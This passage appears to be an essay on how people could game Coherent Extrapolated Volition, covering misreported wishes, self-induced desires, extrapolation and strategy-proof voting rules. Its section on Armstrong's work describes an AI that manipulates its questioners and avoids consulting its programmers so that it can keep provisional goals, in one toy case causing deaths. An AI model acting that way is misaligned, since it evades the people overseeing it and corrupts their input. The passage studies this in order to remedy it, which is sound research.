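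The commenter also questions whether equal weight would keep the peace. The obvious way to prevent a fight is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to start one. Equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved in AI, and these are the people best placed to stop the project or seize it. The commenter argues that making everyone rich through rapid growth would only help with people who want happy, normal lives. Many people also care about what the rest of the world is like, and those wishes will conflict however rich everyone becomes.

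This is a strong objection to the claim that equal weight removes the motive to fight, but a weaker argument for any alternative. If people's weight depended on their influence before the count, everyone would have a reason to grab influence beforehand, and those with little would have less reason to let the project continue. Negotiated weights would also be harder to check than a rule with no exceptions, and a few governments and companies negotiating them would probably favour themselves. A reply below the comment points to later additions to the page, including the check by contributors. That check gives more weight to people who contributed more, so it restores some of the extra influence that equal counting takes away.

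Designers could also be tempted to try several populations and keep the one whose result they liked. Yudkowsky allows for other populations if the first attempt produces something the programmers want no part of. They might then extrapolate an idealised generic human, or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. But he suggests a limit of three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three), and he would call it gerrymandering if the programmers searched for a solution that especially suited them. Someone who previewed all five rules in the comment and picked a favourite would be using 2.3 bits.

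### What people say

Once a person is counted, the AI still has to find out what they want. Yudkowsky points out, for example, that a six-month-old's mind contains no wish to become an adult. That idea comes from genes and parents. An AI that read only the infant's mind, and took it literally, might help the infant become an extremely capable infant. So designers who count infants must also decide whether the AI should read anything besides the infant's mind.

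The AI could simply ask most people what they want. Their answers would be the easiest input to distort, because lying takes little effort. People can misstate both what they want and how much they want it. Someone who would merely prefer a new road to be built elsewhere can say that it would ruin their life. The AI could look for contradictions between a person's answers, or between their answers and their conduct. This might expose someone who claims to care deeply about the poor but never gives them anything. It would work less well for wishes about the distant future, because hardly anyone has had occasion to act on them.

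Software can also lose information about strength of feeling even when nobody lies. In a test reported in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, AI copies of people closely matched the average human rating of how fair it is to target advertising by demographic group. But the copies' ratings clustered around the middle, while people were more likely to use the whole scale. An AI that made this error in CEV could get the average wish right but miss the strong objections that are supposed to block it.

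The questioner can distort the answers too. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, considers an AI that learns its goals by asking people about them. Until it finishes learning, it must act on provisional goals, which can give it a reason to prefer some answers. To get the answers it prefers, it could choose whom to ask, question people when they are tired, or ask leading questions. It could also exploit people's different reactions to two formally quite similar cases: diverting a train so that it kills one person instead of several, and pushing someone in front of the train.

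In a deliberately silly example from Armstrong, an AI gives a probability of one half to each of two moral theories, one on which baking cakes is good and one on which causing deaths is good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also first ask its programmers which theory is right, and it already expects them to say "cake". If it asks, it will become certain that baking cakes is good and bake one, for a score of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will remain undecided, and causing three deaths will have an expected score of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for baking a cake. It therefore chooses not to ask and causes the deaths.

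Armstrong's remedy resembles a rule of probability: if you know that tomorrow's evidence will convince you of something, you should believe it today. Under his remedy, nothing the AI does should change the probability it expects to give each moral theory. An AI that foresees the answer "cake" would then already believe that cake is right, and would gain nothing by avoiding the question. Armstrong shows that the condition must also hold given any particular fact. Otherwise, the AI could still have a reason to avoid hearing that the right option is whichever one turns out to be harder. He also describes an AI that is indifferent to changes in its goals and so has no reason to encourage or prevent them.

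In CEV, the AI has to study people before it has the goals that the study is meant to supply. It might begin with books, websites and psychology research, then ask people about whatever remained unclear. Even if everyone answered honestly, the result could still depend on which answers the AI was biased toward.

### What people do

Faking behaviour is usually harder than lying. Someone who wants to look devoted to a cause, for example, has to give it time or money. The pretence may show in a sudden change after the designers announce the procedure, or in a difference between the person's public and private behaviour. But many of the small actions that software records, such as clicks, are easy to fake.

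Recommendation systems already infer people's wishes from behaviour, and many users know it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people change their behaviour to steer such a system. They recruited 750 people to listen to songs on a custom music player for two five-minute sessions, and analysed 657 of them. At the start, they told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and told the rest that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song, and told a third group nothing about how it worked. In fact, the player chose songs at random in both sessions, so any differences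 between the groups had to come from what people believed.

Participants who thought ratings mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who thought listening time mattered. Expecting recommendations also led people to rate 3.6 more songs, skip three more songs within the first five seconds, and spend less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to teach the algorithm faster.

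Cen and colleagues point out that people who were told about listening time rated three fewer songs than people who were told nothing, although their instructions never mentioned ratings. This is good evidence that people were acting on a theory of how the algorithm worked, and not just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. It is less clear that they were all doing so for their own benefit. If they were, the information should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations, and the experiment found no strong evidence that it did. Some participants may have been acting out of habit or trying to be helpful. The information also changed their ratings much more clearly than their listening times, as one might expect if people mostly adjust whatever is easiest to change.

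In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they do this sort of thing on real platforms. Some ignore songs they like because they don't want hundreds more of the same kind. Others browse in private mode or keep separate accounts for different moods.

Most of this isn't gaming in the sense that matters for CEV. Someone who skips a guilty pleasure is hiding a real desire, but she may be giving the algorithm a better idea of what she would want on reflection. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a paper on how people give feedback to recommenders, describes a mathematical model in which users know the system is learning their tastes and steer it through their early viewing choices, which lets it distinguish their tastes clearly. An AI that treated all strategic behaviour as deception would misunderstand these people.

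The music experiment also differs from CEV because each listener was steering recommendations only for themselves. A newer study, *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025), covers attempts to influence what others see. It surveyed 100 American users of recommendation platforms. Of these, 68 had deliberately interacted with something to affect their own recommendations, and 20 had done so to affect other people's. Sixty-two had deliberately avoided content for their own sake, and 20 had done so to affect others. In all, 32 had tried to influence other people's recommendations in at least one of these ways. Of the 20 who had interacted with something to promote it, 16 mentioned sources that they liked or morally supported. Of the 20 who had avoided content to affect others, eight wanted to limit things they considered harmful. The sample is small and the answers rely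 on memory.

So people may distort a collective result for generous reasons, and the distortion may help. Fedorova and colleagues analyse recommenders that predict one person's tastes from those of others. The system simplifies everybody's preferences, which can leave out the unusual tastes of a small group, whose members then get recommendations for popular things they don't want. If enough other users pretend to like something the group likes, the system registers the group's tastes. The pretence has to be strong enough to have this effect, but not so strong that the system classifies the helpers as members of the group.

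They tested this idea in a simulation with data from the book site Goodreads. They altered the records of 80% of the users who mainly read the 30 most popular young-adult books, so that each user appeared to have read one of ten niche books and some earlier work by the same author. Recommendations for the readers of those niche books improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. If an AI overlooked small groups during CEV, friends of an overlooked minority would likewise have a good motive for faking devotion to its wishes, because honest behaviour would produce a worse result.

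People's behaviour can also mislead an AI when none of them is trying to influence it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment on a platform's content moderation campaign. The campaign temporarily changed what users did, the recommender learned from the changed behaviour, and the effects on what people saw and did outlasted the campaign. The result was a more engaging platform, which the campaign's designers had not intended. A government that knew when the AI would observe its citizens could do something similar on purpose, for example by making everybody attend patriotic rallies for a year beforehand.

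### Changing yourself before the reading

If the AI could read people's minds perfectly, it would be useless to lie or pretend. But people could still change what they want before the reading, for example by taking a pill that gives them a new desire.

The economist Thomas Schelling describes a similar tactic in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagines a man who wants to buy a house for no more than $16,000. The man makes a binding bet with a third party that he will lose if he pays more, forfeiting $5,000, and he shows the seller proof. He can now say truthfully that a price of $17,000 would cost him $22,000. Because he has changed his own incentives, he has no need to misrepresent them, and a perfect lie detector would strengthen his position.

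Another way to do this is to hand the decision to someone who wants something different. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed in 1987 how this can work for competing companies. For example, suppose two firms sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is $12 minus the total number of units sold. If both owners simply maximise profit, each firm sells four units and earns $16. Now one owner hires a manager who values each unit sold at $3 on top of the profit it brings. This manager will sell six units. The other firm can see that, and its best response is to cut back to three. The profit on each unit is now $3, so the first owner, who cares only about profit, earns $18 instead of $16, while the other firm earns $9.

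Someone who changes herself before the reading is like that owner, and her later self is like the manager. Since a few strong wishes can outweigh many weak ones in CEV, she has an obvious reason to strengthen her feelings. A woman who would quite like the AI to protect wolves could spend a year living with campaigners and watching films of wolves in traps, until she could hardly bear to think about it. The AI would then correctly find that she felt very strongly about wolves.

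This would be much harder on her than lying. She would have to live with the distress, and she might come to want things she would once have thought excessive. Unlike an owner who can dismiss a manager, people can't always get rid of a passion once they have acquired it. One person among eight billion would probably have far too little effect on the result to justify the trouble. It would make more sense for a movement of ten million people who agreed to change together.

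Their opponents could do the same. If both owners in the example choose their managers this way, each firm earns about $11.50, less than the $16 it would have earned if neither had tried it. Similarly, if everyone intensified their wishes before the reading, their relative influence might stay roughly the same, but eight billion people would be more upset.

Reading minds could help expose this kind of gaming, since the AI might find the memory of the plan along with the new desire. To hide the plan, the wolf campaigner would have to forget why she went to live with the campaigners, or come to believe she had gone for some other reason. But people also shape their own desires for reasons that have nothing to do with CEV. A monk may pray for stronger faith, and a recovering alcoholic may work to stop wanting to drink. The AI would have to judge why each person had changed, and many would have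 had more than one reason. It could instead leave the question to extrapolation, since a planted desire might not survive reflection.

As in the Dr. Evil case, timing matters, because if the designers announce a date for the reading, people have until then to change themselves. A surprise reading would give them less opportunity, and a reading of people as they were before anyone had heard of the procedure would give them none. The AI can't scan a brain as it was twenty years ago, but it can read old letters, purchase records and search histories. People may have written those letters to impress a lover or an employer, but not to influence an AI they knew nothing about. However, such records are very uneven, because more than two billion people still don't use the internet, and many of them have left little writing of any kind.

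## Extrapolating each person, and which distortions survive it

Whatever method the AI uses to read people's desires, it works out what each person would want with more knowledge and reflection before acting. This might undo any distortion. In a comment on *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky's 2008 essay about morality, one reader argues that strategic voting isn't an issue when the AI extrapolates people and reads off their opinions.

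The 2004 definition supports this hope because the AI should count only the desires a person would want counted. Yudkowsky has the AI ask "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?" before asking what that volition favours.

By the same argument, people would gain nothing by gaming the extrapolation. People distort their desires for a purpose, such as getting more than their share. The extrapolated self knows this, because it understands its own motives far better than the living person does. If the AI asks that self whether the distorted desire should count, it will say no, because a better version of the person would be ashamed of the trick. The AI then drops the desire, so anyone who expected this would have no reason to try.

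Most of these steps concern what the extrapolated self knows, but whether it would be ashamed depends on its character, which varies from person to person.

### Spite, conviction and selfishness

Arbital describes someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes he wants this out of kindness. If he could see a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. Suppose he also spends the months before the AI reads him working himself into a rage about shoes, so that it will count his objection as strong. The AI will find real rage, but the man doesn't want to be spiteful, and once his extrapolated self sees where the rage comes from, it will ask the AI to leave it out.

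Fred's plan to kill Steve fails for the same reason. Yudkowsky adds that Fred hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody, and that this hope gets stronger over the years, even after Fred learns that such beings are a myth. So a wish to be better can outlast the false beliefs that came with it. The shoe campaigner's attempt also fails as long as he dislikes spite, even if he has forgotten that he ever planned to influence the vote, so the AI doesn't need to catch him cheating.

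The woman who spent a year making herself care desperately about wolves is a harder case. Her extrapolated self knows that she did it to strengthen her vote, but when the AI asks whether her feelings about wolves should count, she may say yes and mean it. She might explain that she began for a bad reason and then saw what traps do to animals. People often endorse convictions they set out to acquire. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal gave advice to people who wanted to believe in God but couldn't. He told them to act like believers, taking holy water and having masses said, until they believed. Someone for whom this worked probably wouldn't want their faith discounted because of how it began.

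Her wish may even have gained weight for a second reason, since Yudkowsky counts a more settled philosophy as well as stronger emotions.

Extrapolation would remove some acquired convictions because they rest on mistakes. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* argues that Catholicism would not survive reflection, because it is false and believers have to avoid certain simple, true thoughts to keep believing it. Catholics would reject the example, but the same reasoning applies to any creed that depends on a factual error. A man who joined a sect and came to long for the end of the world because of a prophecy would probably stop longing for it if he learned that the prophecy was forged. The wolf campaigner has no such error to correct, because everything she believes about traps is true.

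The AI could instead extrapolate her from the person she was before that year. Yudkowsky writes that extrapolation has to start "from the foothills of your current self", which suggests starting with the woman as she is now. But he also lets the AI examine the history of Fred's mind, so it could presumably examine hers. Her conviction will reappear in the extrapolation if her earlier self would have come to care this much simply by learning what happens to wolves, but not if it came only from the company she kept.

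This seems a fair test, but the AI would have to reconstruct her earlier self from records. Some values also come from experience, which may be hard to replace with information. In a comment on *Mahatma Armstrong* (Armstrong, 2013), a post about how extrapolation could go wrong, Nancy Lebovitz says that people can extrapolate only so much about experiences they haven't had. For example, a man who never wanted children may love his daughter more than anything, but a version of him from before her birth might not, however much the AI told it about fatherhood.

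Extrapolation does least to correct distortions introduced by people who are selfish even on reflection. Suppose a rich man wants a private moon, and trains himself to find any future without one unbearable. His extrapolated self knows why he did this, still approves, and wants the AI to count the desire in full. Since the AI leaves out only what he would want left out, it has no reason to refuse. Greater intelligence may only convince him that he should have trained himself to want even more.

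Readers of the Dr. Evil story disagreed about such people. One suggested that extrapolation would make Dr. Evil's present intentions irrelevant, and that his improved self might want to reverse the trick. Another replied that designers should assume he would still be evil after enough reflection, perhaps because of brain damage. The first reader may be right about most people, but a safeguard against cheating has to work on those most willing to cheat. One selfish man with one vote can do little harm, but if one person in a hundred were like him, there would be 80 million such people.

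Yudkowsky considers a much worse case, in which only 20% of people are nice or would become nice on reflection. The other 80% might vote to rewrite the procedure to include only themselves. He thinks it unlikely that most people have no wish to be better, because that wish looks universal across cultures, though he calls this reasoning worthless. He declines to extrapolate people's compassion without their hatred, because somebody would have to decide which emotions were good, and he wants the AI to draw on everyone's own ability to judge that. This fits his aim of not imposing the programmers' morals, but it leaves each person's conscience as the only check on that person's attempts to game the vote.

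Decent people might approve of cheating too. Someone who faked devotion to the wishes of a minority she believed the AI was neglecting might be proud of it on reflection. But her extrapolated self would know whether the AI had really neglected anyone, and if it hadn't, she would have no reason to keep up the pretence.

### Strategy after extrapolation

Reading off people's opinions may not prevent strategic voting, because an extrapolated self that knows everything the AI knows also knows how the AI will combine people's wishes. Letting that self choose which of its desires count might remove some distortions, but it also gives the self a way to use this knowledge. For example, a woman may love both parks and libraries. Her extrapolated self knows that the libraries are safe because nearly everybody wants them. If leaving out her love of libraries would give her love of parks more weight,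 she may ask the AI to leave it out. This could distort the result even though every desire the AI counts is real. Whether it works depends on how the AI combines people's wishes.

Arbital tries to prevent another kind of strategy in a three-stage procedure, which addresses the worry that most people might be selfish at heart. Suppose that 90% of humanity, even after faithful extrapolation, would favour a world in which they could own artificial people as slaves. The people who built, funded or permitted the AI would then have created something they find monstrous.

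The AI therefore begins by extrapolating everyone. Next, it extrapolates only the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution, and asks them to accept or reject the first result as a whole. If they accept it, the AI carries it out. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person that would ignore other people's interests if it had unchecked power. If the contributors reject this fallback as well, the AI shuts down safely.

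In the first stage, the AI deletes extrapolated people's worries about the check. Arbital explains that the check would otherwise have a "UDT influence" on the outcome. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent picks the policy that works out best overall, including in cases where someone else is only predicting what the agent would do. A president can similarly shape the law without vetoing anything, because legislators leave out provisions they expect the president to reject.

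The check could influence CEV in the same way. Suppose the selfish majority most wants unlimited slavery, but would settle for a version with a few rules that the contributors could barely tolerate. If the majority know about the check, they will ask for the milder version and get it. If the AI has deleted their concern about the check, they will ask for what they really want, the contributors will reject it, and the selfish parts of those people will drop out of the next extrapolation.

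The AI also deletes the contributors' strategic thoughts about what would happen after a rejection. Suppose they would score the first result 70 out of 100 and consider anything above 40 tolerable. Without the deletion, they could reject that result because they expected the fallback to score 90. The option to reject is meant as a safety check, so Arbital's proposal is for them to judge only whether the first result is too horrible to allow.

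The fallback might remove the man with the private moon, or at least the part of him that wants it whatever the cost to others. A man who would ignore everyone else if he had the power has little reason to complain when they ignore that part of him, and Arbital calls this poetic justice. But the AI applies this filter only if the contributors reject the first result, and they may not find one man's moon horrible enough to reject it. The filter also targets disregard for other people, so it may miss the wolf campaigner, who may respect others and still have inflated her wish. The deletions also don't change anyone who sincerely wants to harm others. In 2023, Yudkowsky added a warning to the page that some people may want to harm others for its own sake, not as a negotiating tactic.

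These deletions also raise the question of whether the AI still represents the person. A defender could point out that judges in many American trials don't let jurors consider the defendant's possible sentence, because it might distort their view of whether he is guilty, yet the jurors still reach their own verdict. Similarly, a person who no longer worries about the contributors' check could keep all her other values, and would state them more honestly.

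But jurors know that they are following such a rule, and a worry about being checked isn't always a tactic. A conscientious woman might ask whether the people who have to live with a plan could accept it. The thought that someone may reject her proposal gives her a reason to make it fairer. If the AI deletes that thought too broadly, it will extrapolate someone more ruthless than she is. It could try to remove only her wish to pass this particular check and keep her concern for the people her plan affects. That might represent her well enough, but the AI would have to separate two motives that she may never have separated herself.

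### When small causes change the result

The cases so far have assumed that a person's mind leads to one extrapolated self. Marcello, a commenter in the discussion of *The Meaning of Right*, questioned this. He suggested that the order in which people hear arguments, and their mood at the time, might determine which arguments they come to trust. Parts of the brain may sometimes compete to settle a moral dilemma, he suggested, and a cup of coffee might decide the outcome. Extrapolation could then have several basins of attraction, meaning that nearby starting points may lead to quite different stable views. Or there could be no basins, and people's views would never settle.

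Yudkowsky replied that a friendly AI should act where coherence exists and not where it doesn't. Wei Dai asked why anyone should expect coherence to exist. He imagined a hostile superintelligence finding an argument that would convert you to some morality and then stop you from listening to any other, and asked whether it could do the same to someone else with a different morality. When someone suggested that most people wouldn't want an AI to turn them into paperclips, he answered that they hadn't yet heard the argument that would make them want it.

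That may be too pessimistic, but Dai was right to ask what the designers would do if the AI halted without an answer. The 2004 essay says that an AI facing too much chaos should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. These responses are safe in one sense, but they don't help a civilisation that needs emergency aid.

Armstrong describes how a person could also go wrong through a series of reasonable steps. His imagined self wants to be more altruistic. The improved version values all humans equally and cares more about animals, and the next extends equal concern to everything sentient. Later versions find the boundary of sentience arbitrary and include all living things, then find the boundary of life unclear and include art and beauty. The sixth version values everything. The seventh sees animals eating one another and damaging valuable rocks, so it decides to destroy all life and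 keep everything else in stasis.

Each version of the person chooses the next, so asking whether the person would want each change gives no warning of where the changes lead. Armstrong says that if his wish to be more altruistic leads here, he must change the path, and he wants his initial values to dominate when they conflict strongly with later ones. Yudkowsky answered with a joke in which he shows the AI this sequence as an example of what not to do, and the AI asks him to identify the first forbidden step and state the general rule against it.

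One commenter suggested that the original Armstrong should have to approve each new version before the AI goes further. Another objected with the example of an eighteenth-century man who refuses to give black people rights because women would be next. His present self would block an improvement because he doesn't yet understand the reasons for it. Requiring approval would also preserve wishes that people had distorted before the reading. The man who worked himself into a rage about green shoes might well refuse to become someone who doesn't mind them.

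### Influence without control

An extrapolation that is sensitive to small causes would be much harder to game. Suppose the outcome will be A if a woman drinks coffee on the morning of the reading and B if she drinks tea, but she has no way of knowing this. As far as she can tell, A has a 50% chance either way. Her choice decides the outcome, but she can't use that influence to get what she wants.

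Yudkowsky jokes about something similar when he offers to roll thirteen dice to set the random seeds of the AI's program, then auction them on eBay as the dice that decided the fate of humanity. He also says that Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* started him thinking about volition, and jokes that readers should blame Egan for the next billion years. Egan may have influenced CEV more than almost anyone, but he wasn't taking part in it.

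The woman with the coffee isn't participating in any satisfying sense either. Yudkowsky wanted to know that his choices had played a role, and hers did, but her reasons for making them had no bearing on the result. She would have had the same effect if she had drunk coffee because of a headache, or because the shop had run out of tea. If people want to participate so that what they care about affects what happens, this kind of influence offers them very little.

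It also may not protect the result from someone who can predict the effects. Nobody can absorb everything the AI knows at once, so the AI has to choose what to tell each extrapolated person and in what order. One commenter on Armstrong's post points out that a hundred heartwarming stories might make someone care more about others, while a hundred stories about people mistreating each other might make them care less. Whoever chooses the order of the stories might therefore be able to steer that person's vote.

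Extrapolation could also have the opposite fault and lead many different people to the same endpoint. Armstrong imagines ten trillion moral starting points that lead to only a thousand endpoints, and thinks the process would then be clearly flawed. If humanity's eight billion people were spread over a thousand endpoints, an average of eight million would share each one. Most lies and planted desires would make no difference because they wouldn't move anyone to a new endpoint, but neither would most of the details that make people individuals.

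A defender of CEV can reply that reflective people would correct for order effects. Hardly anyone wants their deepest values to depend on which argument they heard first. Once extrapolated people learned that the order of the arguments had shaped their values, they would keep thinking until they reached a view that didn't depend on that order.

Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The AI could work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences go in a circle. If the answer varied wildly with how the AI explained this, it could fall back on something simpler, such as letting them choose their own topping. That fallback is sensible for pizza but harder to apply to a decision about the whole world, because people can't each have a different outcome.

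In the discussion of *The Meaning of Right*, Dai wrote that there seemed to be plenty of evidence that people's moral views depend on the order in which they hear arguments. Living people can't see what they would have concluded if they had heard the arguments in a different order. An AI could show this to extrapolated people, which would make the problem much easier to notice, though not necessarily to solve.

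Even if some of it remains, the result might still be good. In a later reply to Marcello, the commenter orthonormal imagines a thousand copies of the AI researcher Paul Christiano living together comfortably and discussing what the AI should do until a large majority agrees. Slightly different versions of this procedure might reach very different conclusions, but orthonormal would be fairly happy with one picked at random. This is a reasonable defence of the outcome, but the procedure gives the rest of humanity no part in choosing it.

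Another commenter on *The Meaning of Right* suggests weighting each endpoint by the share of starting points and orders of argument that lead to it. Twenty arguments have more than two quintillion possible orders, but the AI could try a random sample. Suppose a woman ends up wanting strong protection for wolves after 70% of the orders, and her brother after 40%. The difference would then reflect their characters and not what the AI happened to tell them first, so each would have a more meaningful part in the result. But they could also manipulate these percentages. The brother could predict that spending a year with wolf campaigners would raise his figure, perhaps to 60%.

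## Combining the extrapolated wishes without rewarding strategy

After extrapolating everyone, the AI has to combine eight billion volitions into one result. The method it uses determines whether the woman who loves both parks and libraries can gain by hiding her love of libraries. If the AI adds up the support for each project separately, she gains nothing by hiding it. If it gives each person a fixed amount of influence to divide among their wishes, she does better by putting all of hers into parks and relying on other people to support the libraries. Economists call a rule strategy-proof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misrepresenting what they want, and they have known for fifty years that such rules are rare.

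### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that almost no voting rule is strategy-proof. *Models in Political Economy* (Osborne, 2025) states the result for three or more options, which people may rank in any order without ties. The rule must always pick exactly one option without using a lottery, and if everyone has the same favourite, it must pick that option. The only strategy-proof rule that meets these conditions is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person always gets their favourite. It is strategy-proof because the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else's ranking affects the result.

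Majority voting is strategy-proof with two options, but with three it can fail to be. Suppose a town can build a park, a library or a pool. Ann ranks them in that order. Ben prefers the library, then the pool, then the park. Cara prefers the pool, then the park, then the library. Two of the three prefer the park to the library, two prefer the library to the pool, and two prefer the pool to the park. The town's rule is to build the option that beats each of the others by a majority, but here no option does. The town has to build something, so suppose it builds the park, which is Ben's last choice. If Ben claims that the pool is his favourite, the pool beats both the park and the library, and the town builds it. Ben prefers that to the park. Cara could have gained by misreporting in the same way if the town had chosen the library, and Ann could have if it had chosen the pool.

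Osborne's proof covers every rule, including those that ignore majorities. It starts with any strategy-proof rule and any two options, and moves those two to the top of everyone's ranking, keeping each person's order between them. The rule must then pick one of the two, and the choice can depend only on who prefers which, since otherwise someone could gain by misreporting. Repeating this for each pair produces a ranking for the whole group, which agrees with any unanimous preference and orders each pair using only people's preferences between those two options. Kenneth Arrow had already proved that, with three or more options, a consistent ranking can meet both conditions only by copying one person's ranking. That person is also a dictator under the original rule.

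Changing the form of the ballot doesn't avoid the theorem. Suppose designers asked people for points or essays, combined them however they liked, and found that each person had a best way to fill in the ballot, whatever anyone else did. An official could then ask people for their true rankings and fill in the ballots for them. This procedure would be a strategy-proof rule for combining rankings, so it would have to be a dictatorship or break one of the theorem's other conditions. An AI running CEV could easily act as this official. If it voted or bargained skilfully on everyone's behalf, the theorem would apply to the whole process, from people's wishes to the final result.

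### When the theorem applies to CEV

The theorem concerns inputs that people can alter. If the AI correctly reads minds as they were before anyone had heard of the procedure, people can't misrepresent their preferences. The AI could then safely use a rule that would work badly in an election. Ben couldn't pretend to love the pool, because the AI would see that he prefers the library.

People could again game the result if they can lie, put on an act or change themselves before the AI reads them. An extrapolated self also has something like a ballot if it tells the AI which of its desires to count. The AI could ignore what it is told, but it would then count desires that people don't want counted, which goes against Yudkowsky's definition.

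However, the theorem guarantees only that someone could gain by misreporting in some situation. Such situations may be rare, and people may not recognise them. Ben's trick works because he knows how Ann and Cara rank the options. Most living people know far too little about everyone else's wishes to do this on a world scale, but their better-informed extrapolated selves might know enough.

### Averages, medians and menus

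Some rules avoid the theorem's result because people's wishes have a simple structure. Suppose five people want the AI to keep 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 90% of the land around them wild. The average is 42%. The person who wants 60% can claim to want 100%, which raises the average to 50%, closer to what she wants. The median, the middle value, is 30%. It stays there if she claims 100%, and it falls if she claims less than 30%, which is worse for her. Nobody else can gain either. The person in the middle already has what he wants, and the others can only move the median further from what they want.

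*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a general test for strategy-proofness that helps explain this. A strategy-proof rule in effect offers each person a menu that depends only on what everybody else reports, and gives them their favourite item on it. In the example, the other four people's reports give the woman who wants 60% a menu running from 20% to 30%, so she gets 30%, the closest option to her wish. Under averaging, she can get anything from 30% to 50% depending on what she claims, but an honest answer gets her only 42%.

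Under the median rule, the woman can move the outcome within a ten-point range, and she has no reason to lie. This goes some way towards what Yudkowsky wanted, because her wishes can affect the outcome without her being tempted to manipulate them.

Averaging loses information once everyone understands how it works. The three people who want less than the average will claim 0%, and the two who want more will claim 100%. The result is 40%, which happens to be close to the honest average. But the AI has learned only whether each person wants more or less than the average, so it can no longer tell someone who wants 60% from someone who wants 90%.

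The median works because each person has a favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black noticed the advantage of the median in 1948, and in 1980 Hervé Moulin described all the strategy-proof rules for preferences of this kind. But many reasonable wishes don't fit this pattern. For example, three people might be choosing between no flood wall, a half-height wall and a full one. The first prefers none, then half, then full. The second prefers half, then none, then full. The third wants a full wall but thinks a half-height one would waste money, so her second choice is none. If all three answer honestly, the median is half. If the third person claims to want no wall, the median becomes none, which she prefers to half.

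Some of Moulin's rules are more cautious. If the question is how far the AI should intervene in human affairs, it could stop at the furthest point that at least 90% of people want it to reach or pass. Then 10% of people could hold it back, and nobody could gain by exaggerating. That would suit Yudkowsky's wish for a procedure that is "conservative about saying 'yes,'" and takes care to detect a "no". But the 10% could hold the AI back even if they hardly cared about the question.

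The median also resists manipulation by groups. In the land example, if the people who want 60% and 90% both claim 100%, the result is still 30%. This would be an excellent rule for CEV if everyone's wishes were about amounts of a single thing. But a choice about the future of humanity involves many questions, and people's answers to one often depend on how the others turn out.

### Lotteries and payments

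Designers could instead drop the condition that rules out lotteries. In 1977 Gibbard considered rules that mix voting with chance. The simplest picks one person at random and does what that person wants. Nobody can gain by lying, because their answer matters only if they are chosen, and then they get whatever they ask for. Gibbard showed that if people may have any preferences at all, hardly any other acceptable rule prevents people from gaining by lying. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that more rules do so if people's preferences have a simpler structure.

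In CEV, a lottery would give each person a one in eight billion chance of deciding everything. This treats everyone equally, but it can miss the best compromise. Suppose a hundred people each have a different favourite film but share a second choice they like almost as much. A lottery over their favourites will never pick that second choice. This is a serious drawback, because CEV is supposed to look for wishes that people share, including those that are nobody's favourite.

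The AI could hold a separate lottery for each question, so that no single person would control the whole future. But the person chosen for a dangerous question could still favor a disaster. If one person in a thousand would welcome some disaster, there would be a 0.1% chance of it each time the question came up.

Charging people for their influence can produce honest answers without giving up compromise. In the best-known method, developed by William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, anyone whose wishes change the decision pays what the change costs everyone else. Suppose Ann and Ben each value a park at $30, and Cara would pay $50 to avoid it. The total is +$10, so the town builds the park. Without Ann, the total would have been −$20 and there would be no park, so she pays $20. Ben pays $20 for the same reason. Cara could stop the park by claiming that it would cost her $70. But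 she would then pay $60, which is what the park is worth to Ann and Ben, to avoid a $50 loss, so lying would leave her $10 worse off.

This method takes account of how strongly people feel, but two friends can gain by exaggerating together. If Ann and Ben each claim that the park is worth $1,000 to them, either claim alone would be enough for the town to build it. Neither person changes the decision alone, so neither pays anything.

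It is also unclear what currency people would use in CEV. Dollars mean less to the rich, and the AI would be charging people who never agreed to take part. People might instead give up influence over other decisions. Arbital mentions a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a person who is unsure which moral theory is right imagines each theory as a member of a parliament. Each member can use much of its limited influence on the decision that matters most to it. In CEV, someone who wanted to protect animals could likewise use their influence on that. But a limited budget also gives each vegan a reason to save her influence for something else and count on the other vegans to use theirs.

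*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes another use of payments, for getting honest opinions when nobody can check them. One method rewards people whose answers match those of others. This may work well for someone paid to label pictures who doesn't care what happens to the labels, but it would work less well for someone who cares about the future of the world, because the reward for honesty would have to exceed whatever they hoped to gain by lying.

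### Counting how strongly people feel

In Yudkowsky's example of how CEV weighs the strength of wishes, a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%. He offers no formula, but the simplest would be to add up the strengths. Suppose 60 people want something with strength 1, and 10 people oppose it with strength 7. The opponents win by 70 to 60. If they oppose it with strength 1.2, they lose by 60 to 12. Ten people who care only slightly more than everybody else therefore have good reason to make the AI think they care enormously.

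Many strategy-proof voting rules avoid this by ignoring how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe one family of rules in which the AI settles each question separately and considers only which side each person is on. Nobody can gain by exaggerating, because the AI doesn't record how much they care. But the 10 opponents then lose to the 60 supporters however strongly they feel. Choosing a person at random also favours the larger group. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if a few people care intensely and the majority barely care, this lottery can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the possible benefit.

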